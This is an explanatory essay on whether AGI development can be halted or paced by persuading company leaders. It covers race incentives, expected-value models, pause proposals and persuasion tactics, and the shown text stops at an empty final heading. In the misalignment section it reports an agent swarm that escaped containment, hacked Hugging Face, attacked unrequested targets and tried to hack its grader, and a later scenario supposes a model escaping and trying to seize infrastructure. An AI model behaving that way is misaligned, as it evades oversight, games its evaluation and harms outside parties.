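# Can AGI development be halted by appealing to business leaders? The incentives behind the race and the proposals to change them

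## What halting AGI development would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are spending heavily to build it, and several of their leaders say it could be catastrophic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down.

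Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he thinks people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Some of his staff describe the danger more starkly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

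### AGI and the race to build it

The companies do not agree on what they are building. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a person can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition, partly because it leaves out physical tasks such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% using the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people. A model could do well by OpenAI's definition but score poorly on these tests.

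When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Australian specialists disagreed (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*). A call to "halt AGI" is therefore unclear unless it names a capability, and if Huang is right, it comes too late. It is safer to define a halt as stopping the development of more capable models, whatever they are called, either permanently or until a stated condition is met.

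A frontier company is one that trains the most capable models of its time. Frontier companies are in a race when being first is worth so much that each gives up some safety for speed. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that if another safety-minded project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 no longer contain that promise. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

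### Misalignment and recursive self-improvement

A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. This can happen because developers do not write a model's aims line by line. They train it until its behavior scores well, and whatever the model picked up on the way to a good score may differ from what they wanted. (Misuse, where a person directs a model to do harm, is a separate problem with different remedies.)

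In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) alarmed the industry by breaking out of a contained environment and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stressed that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their work. They did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident itself does not establish this forecast.

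Recursive self-improvement is the second reason people give for slowing down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in mid-2026, defines it as the point where an AI system can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The company had not reached that point, but Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). ABC News reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked at Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models at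 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

People now contribute mostly judgment about what to try next. Anthropic tested this judgment on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that moment and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. The best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. On this evidence, AI research still needs human judgment, though the gap between the models and the researchers was shrinking within months.

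Each problem makes the other worse. If a slightly misaligned model helps to build the next one, its faults may carry over and grow. Anthropic concedes that they could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. People would also have to check more work in less time, and human code review had already become a bottleneck at the company. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

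### Four demands that sound alike

People who say "stop" may want any of four things. Anthropic in December 2026 is a useful example for comparing them. It sells several Claude models, constantly runs smaller experiments, and has postponed pretraining its next frontier model until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

A permanent ban would cancel the January run and every later run meant to produce a more capable model. Anthropic might still be able to sell its existing models, depending on how lawmakers wrote the ban. The argument for permanence is that more time would not help. Keep the Future Human, an essay against building AGI, holds that no human institution can reliably control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone who thinks control is a hard but solvable research problem has no reason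 to want a permanent ban.

A pause would postpone the same run until some condition was met. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. OpenAI's 2018 promise had a rough trigger (another project with a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years) but named nobody to decide whether it had been met. Reports often skip these details. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of a pause, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, but Fortune (2026) wrote in June that the company was urging an industrywide pause.

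Pacing means slowing how fast capabilities improve without stopping development. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic's version so far is a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining run, from November to January. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push the frontier to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei recommends that legislation require more than 60. Smaller-scale research continues, and he expects it to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. The real slowdown is therefore shorter than six weeks unless Anthropic chooses to extend the delay.

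The difference between pacing and pausing is partly a matter of wording. Amodei has floated two methods. One is to cap the computing power that goes into AI research. The other, which he prefers, is to block the training and deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards catch up, which amounts to a series of conditional pauses. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) called "pacing" the blander term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

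The mildest demand is that companies delay releases while continuing research. Anthropic has done this too: it held back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Such a delay keeps a model away from hackers and people trying to make bioweapons. It does little about misalignment inside the company, and almost nothing about recursive self-improvement, because staff can still use the unreleased model to build the next one. To slow self-improvement, a company has to limit its own use of the model. Anthropic did so for one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and the 14-day wait has the same purpose.

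Delays to training and delays to release are easily confused. Anthropic's six-week delay applies to the training of a model that does not yet exist, and the hold on releases was a separate decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presented the six weeks as a delay to the release of an existing model.

### Who could act, and what each controls

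Calls for a halt usually go to chief executives, but other people hold some of the levers.

- Chief executives decide which models to train, when to release them and what the staff work on. Amodei could move a training run and reassign 100 people without waiting for a law.
- Boards appoint and dismiss chief executives and approve the largest commitments. They seldom make technical decisions, so their influence is mostly the threat of replacing the person who does.
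- Investors supply the money for the next model and can refuse to supply it. Those with enough votes can also change the board.
- Cloud and chip suppliers control computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, as Revell reported, and no company could quietly replace a supply of that size. The suppliers also profit from every chip they sell.
- Employees control their own labor and much of what outsiders learn. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if needed, Fortune (2026) reported.
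- Governments can bind every company in their territory at once, restrict exports of chips, and permit rivals to make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. They cannot bind companies abroad. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave that as a reason for doing nothing of the kind: "We can't pause", he said, because China would not.

Amodei is one of the few people able to stop a frontier company, yet he signed the employees' letter petitioning someone else. This suggests that the signatories think the power to halt development lies elsewhere.

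### Changing beliefs and changing payoffs

One way to get any of these people to act differently is to change what they believe about the danger or their duty. An appeal tries to do this with argument, evidence or moral pressure, and leaves the company's legal and financial position as it was. The other way is to change what they gain or lose, for instance with a fine, a license requirement or a rule that also holds back their rivals.

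A little algebra shows why the first can succeed completely and still change nothing. Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at $p$ if the company carries on and at $q$ if it stops alone. Let $L$ be the harm of a catastrophe as the executive weighs it, and $G$ what the company gives up by stopping. Stopping alone makes sense to that executive only if

$$(p - q) \times L > G.$$

An appeal that raises $p$ from 5% to 20% has no effect if it raises $q$ by the same amount, which it will if the executive expects rivals to build the same thing a few months later. But if $L$ is anything like the death of everyone, a one-in-a-thousand gap between $p$ and $q$ ought to outweigh any revenue. A leader who sincerely accepts the warnings and carries on must then either think the gap is about zero (or negative), or give harm to strangers much less weight than an impartial observer would.

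Amodei has publicly stated the first of these. He writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist, which puts $p$ below $q$. More evidence that AI is dangerous will not change the mind of someone who believes that. An appeal would have to show that Anthropic's presence raises the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) argues roughly this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, contending that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to the front to set a good example.

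A rule that binds every frontier company changes the inequality. The risk falls further than it would if one company stopped alone, and each company gives up less because no competitor takes its place. This is why Anthropic can say that it expects to pause if others verifiably do, yet doubt that a pause by one company would do much more than change which company leads.

In practice the two methods overlap. An appeal that persuades a board can become an incentive for the chief executive, whose job may then be at risk. Amodei describes something similar in hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. They have an incentive to adopt it without any change in the law, because they lose staff by ignoring it.

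There are three views on whether any of this could halt the race. Some people think it cannot be stopped, because if one company or country declines to build AGI, another will. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, finds this "collective fatalism" within the industry. Others think the right argument from the right people could persuade the leaders to stop, because they are few, informed and already frightened. A third group thinks only changing the incentives will halt the race. Karpf (2026) takes this view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thinks that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, that regulation shapes what markets reward, and that the companies should not police themselves.

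## The case that the race cannot be stopped

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

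Those few lines contain most of the argument that frontier companies still give for carrying on. Written out, it has four steps:

1. AGI is feasible, and several groups can build it.
2. If one of them abstains, another takes its place, so abstaining changes who builds AGI but not whether anyone does.
3. It is better for a careful group to build it than a careless one.
4. A responsible leader should therefore refuse an appeal to stop.

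Someone can accept this argument and still think AI is dangerous. Warnings can even strengthen it, because the more dangerous AGI is, the more it matters who builds it. If a leader thinks that stopping unilaterally would raise the chance of catastrophe, so that $p - q$ is negative, an appeal that raises $L$ makes stopping look worse.

### Who can build it

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the formula for powerful AI "incredibly simple". He thought powerful AI probably became inevitable when people invented the transistor, or arguably when they learned to control fire.

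But the formula also needs an enormous amount of computing power, and Amodei's own plan relies on this. In the same essay he proposes denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment to slow them down by a few years. If that can work, governments can limit who is able to build AGI by withholding those supplies.

The list is short today and will probably grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about misaligned AI, expects that two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five more will be able to. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) quotes this as an example of the pessimism it is answering. If Yudkowsky is roughly right, a halt is not impossible at the start, but it gets harder to arrange every year.

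### "If we don't, they will"

Amodei wrote in January that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. That is a reason not to stop alone, but it is no reason to refuse a conditional commitment to stop if rivals do. The case against such a commitment depends on his further argument that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. He could see no way to convince them to stop when AI is so valuable and nobody can enforce a deal.

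Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, made the case against treaties in more detail in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. "This seems fanciful to me", he wrote of an international agreement on safety. He argued that a government alarmed enough to accept limits would also understand that being a few months behind could mean being behind forever, so it would be tempted to cheat and would expect its rivals to cheat. He contrasted this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with so many thousands of warheads that a secret crash program would have gained either side little. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like disarmament to zero, where a single cheater could overpower everyone.

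This argument depends on forecasts that a lead of months would be decisive and that the winner would control what it had built. If the winner can't control it, no one gains by cheating. According to the summary of *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023), one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI. Aschenbrenner also allows for slowing down. He wants the United States to build up a lead of perhaps two years so that it can give up some of that lead for safety, for instance by delaying six months at a critical moment.

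Anthropic has used the company version of the argument to change its own rules. Its original scaling policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic moved away from such commitments, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Yet Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a forecast of being left behind.

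Even pessimists seem to think one company's exit would make some difference. Yudkowsky guessed that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world about a year later. Grace answers that a year is a lot, because eight billion people would each get another year, and only a little of that time has to go into safety research or diplomacy to matter. Public opinion can also turn quickly, as it did in February 2020. Amodei himself wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

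How long an exit would delay AGI depends on what happens to the company's staff and computing power. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, many of its engineers would join competitors, and its suppliers would sell the computing power to others. The replacement argument would then be close to correct. If the company stopped training more capable models but kept its people and chips for safety research, rivals would gain little beyond its customers. Top engineers are probably hard to replace, since competitors offer them eight- or nine-figure pay, according to Karpf. Some of the staff would presumably leave anyway, but nobody knows how many.

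The effect of a company dropping out also depends on how much it was speeding up everyone else. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that drops out would affect the race by removing some of that acceleration.

There is no good estimate of what a full exit by a leading company would do. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of smaller steps, using a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait through the whole period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly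 all white-collar work about four weeks later. Going by these very uncertain estimates, what a company stops doing seems to matter more than how long it stops.

### Everyone is the careful one

The history of the better-builder argument should worry anyone who uses it. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. Musk agreed. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI company, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its founder, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware. They meant OpenAI to be the careful alternative. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

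Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic to build AI more carefully. By July 2023, Musk and Altman were racing each other, each hoping to build a superintelligence that stayed aligned with human interests (Hagy, 2023). The wish for a careful AI company has now helped create three companies, all of which are racing Google.

Leaders who say they must stay in the race because a less careful company would take their place cannot all be right. In a race between two companies, the more careful one has a reason to stay, and the other should quit and let it win. With more companies, several can truthfully claim to be better than their likely replacement, but the least careful never can. By this logic, at least one leader should accept an appeal to stop, but none does because no leader believes that their company is the least careful.

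Even a company that really is more careful may do harm by racing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is $r$ if a careless company reaches AGI first and $c$ if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race, it wins with probability $w$. Its presence also changes the risk for everybody by $d$, which is positive if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and negative if its example makes the others safer. Joining reduces the overall risk only if

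$$w \times (r - c) > d.$$

With invented values of 20% for $r$, 15% for $c$ and a one-in-three chance that the careful company wins, the left side is about 1.7 percentage points. If the extra competition adds two percentage points of risk, the world would be safer without the careful company.

Amodei argues that $d$ is negative because competition for recruits makes rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz disagrees about both sides of the inequality. He complains that Anthropic induces others to race, which implies a higher $d$, and he thinks even its standards are "woefully inadequate", which makes $r - c$ small. Grace also suspects that $r - c$ is small, because if superhuman systems will not have acceptable values by default, it matters little whether the people who switch them on have good intentions, though she admits she would still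 want very much to be in the room.

Most of the public argument is about whether Anthropic is sincere. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Sincerity affects how careful the company will be, but we can infer very little about $d$ from it, and a perfectly sincere company could still be making the race worse.

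A careful developer may not need to win the race. Grace built a simple model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and speed, and the rival puts everything into speed. In one version, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and half the benefit of the careful developer's safety work carries over to the rival. If the careful developer works only on safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero. This is still its best choice, because losing to a half-safe rival is better than an even race in which neither side is safe. Grace says the model is flawed and other plausible settings give other answers. A lot depends on whether the rival would use the safety work. It also matters whether a company that has fallen behind could still do useful safety work, and Anthropic's policy assumes that it couldn't.

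### The cost of waiting

Some people would oppose a halt even if it were achievable. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, a halt would also lead to deaths, because some people would die of diseases that AI could have cured, though no one could identify them.

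Grace and Nate Sharpe both reply that narrower AI could deliver many of the benefits. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe points to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has no goals of its own. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because Amodei expects powerful AI to compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, and it is far from clear that a collection of specialized tools could do the same.

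About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 30 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.4 percentage points. Anyone who puts that chance at 10% or more, and thinks a year of safety work would remove at least a twentieth of it, should favor the delay.

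The lost benefits are therefore a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weak one to a pause of a year or two, if people use the time well. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that the picture is now "totally different".

### Inevitability

The argument rests on a feeling that technology advances whatever anyone decides. Grace replies that the world "barely pursues any technologies" out of all those it could. People leave some alone because they are useless, as a machine that would probably kill its makers would be. They have also held back valuable ones, such as human cloning, over safety or ethics. Commercial pressure is also often weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until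 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

The story of penicillin shows that valuable things do not get built automatically. It is less useful as a guide to AI, because nobody is overlooking AI the way people overlooked penicillin. Grace argues more convincingly that people treat any pressure, however small, as if it were unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay.

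Sharpe writes that "inevitable" is "a choice, not a physical law". But he accepts that the incentives to build AGI may be much larger than those behind technologies that people have restrained before, and that compliance would be harder to verify. He doesn't think a pause on all frontier development is feasible or quite warranted yet. He would rather governments and companies agree now on the warning signs that would trigger one.

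He also thinks that assuming coordination is impossible is "self-fulfilling", because each company bases its decision partly on what it expects the others to do. If they all expect the others to build AGI, they all build it. A chief executive who announces that nobody can stop the race is also telling his rivals that he won't stop. In the same essay where Amodei calls stopping AI untenable, he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. But the race may not depend only on expectations. If Aschenbrenner is right that cheating would bring a decisive advantage, companies and governments would be tempted to race even if they expected everyone else to hold back.

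Amodei's own statements suggest that some of the obstacles to slowing AI only look fixed. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable", and allowed only for a slight moderation. In September he wrote "We must slow the pace", though he still calls a full stop infeasible. In between, AI progress had sped up and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The formula for building AI was as simple as before, and the economic prize was no smaller. The biggest change was in how dangerous he thought it was to go fast.

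Lifland would test that. His group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing.

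## The case that business leaders can be persuaded

In the summer of 2024, a trainee in MATS, an AI safety research program, tried to show that a frontier company might leave the race without government pressure. The trainee claimed that if everyone with a say at the company believed its next model was almost certain to destroy humanity, they would drop out whatever their rivals did.

### Would Alphabet's board stop DeepMind?

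The trainee's example was Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind. In the scenario, DeepMind is preparing the training run that it expects to produce AGI. A model has already tried and failed to take over important infrastructure, so everybody takes the danger seriously. Hassabis calls a board meeting and convinces the directors that OpenAI is about to start its own run, that the first company to finish will win everything, and that DeepMind can barely control the model it already has. His engineers give the next model a 50% chance of escaping. If it escapes, the company's threat specialists see a 50% chance of human extinction within five years. Going ahead therefore means:

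- a 50% chance of winning the race and becoming the most powerful company ever
- a 25% chance of a large catastrophe, in which the model escapes but people manage to shut it down
- a 25% chance of extinction.

The board could instead put all of DeepMind's resources into alignment and control, and train the model only once it was confident of avoiding a catastrophe. The trainee expects the directors to choose this, because otherwise they would be gambling with their own lives. (The original claim was about near-certain doom, so a 25% risk is a much harder test.)

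Hassabis could plausibly call such a meeting. Scott Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022) quotes him as saying that when AI is close to superintelligence, the best thing might be to pause and analyze the systems in minute detail.

But the scenario omits the number a frightened director most needs, the chance of extinction if Alphabet drops out. That chance depends on what rivals do, so their choices matter a great deal even to a director who cares only about staying alive. Suppose OpenAI's run is as dangerous as DeepMind's. If only the first AGI matters, dropping out leaves the directors with the same 25% risk and no prize. If each run carries a separate 25% risk, dropping out helps a lot, because it lowers the chance of extinction from 44% to 25%. With five companies taking that risk, one exit lowers it only from 76% to 68%.

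In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin asks what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have. He is criticizing racing, but his point is also a problem for the board scenario, because a director gains nothing by being killed by OpenAI's model instead of Alphabet's.

Dropping out could lower the risk in other ways. If Alphabet's board gave up a chance at enormous profits and explained why, governments and OpenAI's directors would probably take notice. DeepMind's safety research might also help the companies still racing. The case for dropping out depends heavily on effects like these, which the scenario doesn't include.

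### What a director stands to lose

Fear of death may be a weaker motive than the trainee assumed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

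$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. A director with only 20 years left should accept slightly more. Even if superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, still above the 25% in the scenario. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

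These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, but a board can also wait. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, high initial risks usually favor a delay, typically of less than ten years. An Alphabet director who wants to live for 1,400 years also has a reason to want somebody to build AGI soon, but little reason to insist that Alphabet build it. If OpenAI's AGI works, its medicines would presumably reach Alphabet's directors too.

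The directors would lose money and power, and how much risk people will accept for those depends on their preferences. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth against a chance of extinction. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, that person may accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the benefits of extra income fall off faster, the acceptable risk drops to around 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even quite cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%. Two directors could therefore vote differently even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

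Real directors won't agree on the facts either. The trainee expects them to know little about rivals' progress and to have no clear sign that the next training run is the dangerous one. They may have to decide quickly and may never hear the engineers' worries, and nobody can have tested a risk model for something that has never happened. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, while his chief executive, Amodei, thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". A board that heard both could easily believe Amodei because his view is more comfortable.

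### Private outreach

If missing information is the problem, the obvious remedy is to talk to the people who make the decisions. Advocates of outreach disagree about whom to approach. Some want to find the person who controls a particular decision, such as whether to publish a technique that makes models more capable, and explain the argument to them. Others want to convince staff more broadly. They imagine an engineer who notices during a training run that a model is rapidly becoming superhuman, stops the run and takes the evidence to management.

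The narrower approach has an advantage in large companies, where promotions and deadlines shape people's work whatever they privately believe. If a company rewards teams for releasing models that pass safety tests, the teams will find ways to pass the tests, even if everyone on them is worried about extinction. Compliance is also easier to check when the request is "don't publish this technique" than when it is "be more careful".

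Outreach may have worked in one small case. Around 2022, an advocate joined the online chat of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that released large language models, and argued for about an hour that the group was helping to shorten the time until AGI. Some members conceded that a technical post had been a mistake, and some admitted to an unhealthy interest in publishing impressive results. The group then started using its models for alignment research, although it had already hinted that it would. The advocate wasn't sure the conversation had made a lasting difference. It was also an easy case, because the members already accepted the danger and had no fortune at stake.

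Convincing someone that AI is dangerous can also backfire. Musk was one of the first prominent people to accept this, and he responded by helping to found OpenAI. Several frontier companies were founded on the argument that AI could kill everyone, so outreach has to persuade people to take a particular action as well as convince them of the danger.

An open letter in October 2025 asked seven of Anthropic's founders to close the company, appealing to their self-interest. The writer guessed at a 7.5% chance of human extinction by 2030 and a 10% chance that whoever won the race would become a permanent world dictator. The writer gave each founder's side a one-in-three chance of winning, so each founder had a 3.3% chance of becoming that dictator. By these estimates, the race was a bad bet even for someone who wanted to rule the world.

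A reader objected that quitting would eliminate a chief executive's chance of becoming dictator but would not obviously reduce the chance of extinction. The Alphabet scenario has the same problem. The writer replied that a former chief executive could work full time to convince other powerful people, or run for office on a promise to pause AI. That is a better argument for leaving, but it depends on how much influence someone keeps after giving up the company it came from.

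### Saying it in public

Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt, think much of the persuading has already happened. They say many leaders of AGI companies privately admit that a saner world would stop, but won't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race. Other people then conclude that hardly anyone in the industry wants to stop. To reverse this, Leahy and Gabe want safety organizations to announce first that AGI progress should stop and that there is otherwise more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Safety staff at the companies would then repeat it, leaders who agreed would join them, and together they would coordinate openly against whoever kept racing.

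The theory treats the race as a Stag Hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others will, and to defect if they won't. Each side lacks confidence that the others will cooperate. Bagiński and Buteau, in *Safety researchers should take public stance* (2025), therefore ask safety researchers to say that they would prefer a ban, even if they stay at a frontier company and help it compete. They point out that the United States kept building nuclear warheads during the Cold War while signaling that it wanted a deal.

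One commenter, who works on capabilities at Anthropic, fits the theory almost perfectly. They think a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other companies felt the same way. A researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed with the whole approach, saying that a ban was politically unrealistic and that employees who called for one would lose influence inside the company. The researcher would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for everyone to be shut down. The 1,100 employees who signed the 2026 letter asked for something milder, a mechanism for slowing down if needed.

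One reader objected that Leahy and Gabe were stretching the word "lying". Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the theory, because people will still underestimate the support for a halt if leaders keep quiet about wanting one, whether or not the silence counts as a lie.

A bigger problem is that some leaders may not secretly want to stop. Leahy and Gabe themselves say that some people, when pressed, turn out to want to keep racing. Amodei says publicly that stopping is both undesirable and infeasible. If he means it, being more honest would not lead him to support a halt.

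By September 2026, part of the sequence had happened. Hubinger had said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and Pachocki had written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes, as Axios reported. Only the later steps, in which leaders join in and companies coordinate, would slow AGI development.

### Shame

Moral stigma might sway people who don't respond to arguments. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) predicts that lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violent attacks will turn the public against the people who build it. Working on AI would ruin researchers' social standing, so they would move to fields such as cybersecurity or games. Investors would avoid AI as some now avoid tobacco, and banks, law firms and cloud companies would drop their AI customers. Laws restricting AI would then become easier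 to pass, as happened with laws against chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s.

The essay argues that stigma would work at first because AI researchers are used to being admired. In fields that have long been stigmatized, such as the genetics of behavior, the people who remain can tolerate disapproval because those who couldn't have left. This suggests that AI would also lose the researchers who minded the stigma and keep the rest.

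There is evidence for that kind of sorting. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) combines surveys, laboratory experiments and administrative data. It finds that work people consider immoral pays more, and that in the laboratory the people most willing to act immorally were more likely to end up doing it. *Social stigma and executive compensation* (Novak and Bilinski, 2018) finds that executives in industries such as tobacco, gambling and alcohol also earn extra pay, which compensates them for worse job prospects and fewer seats on other companies' boards. Stigma does hurt these executives, but their employers can pay them to put up with it. Frontier companies, which already offer top engineers fortunes, could afford a large premium.

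Shame would also affect some companies more than others. Alexander worried in 2022 that a campaign against AI companies would do the most harm to those "most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to reach it in 2044. He made up the dates, and conceded that a gap of 30 years might change the answer. Stigmatizing the whole industry would partly avoid this problem, but the companies that cared least would still be the last to respond.

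An insult may not persuade someone who has already thought about the danger. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, the campaigner Holly Elmore responded "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Carlsmith had already written that technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future, so the insult could only make taking the job more unpleasant.

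### The race to the top

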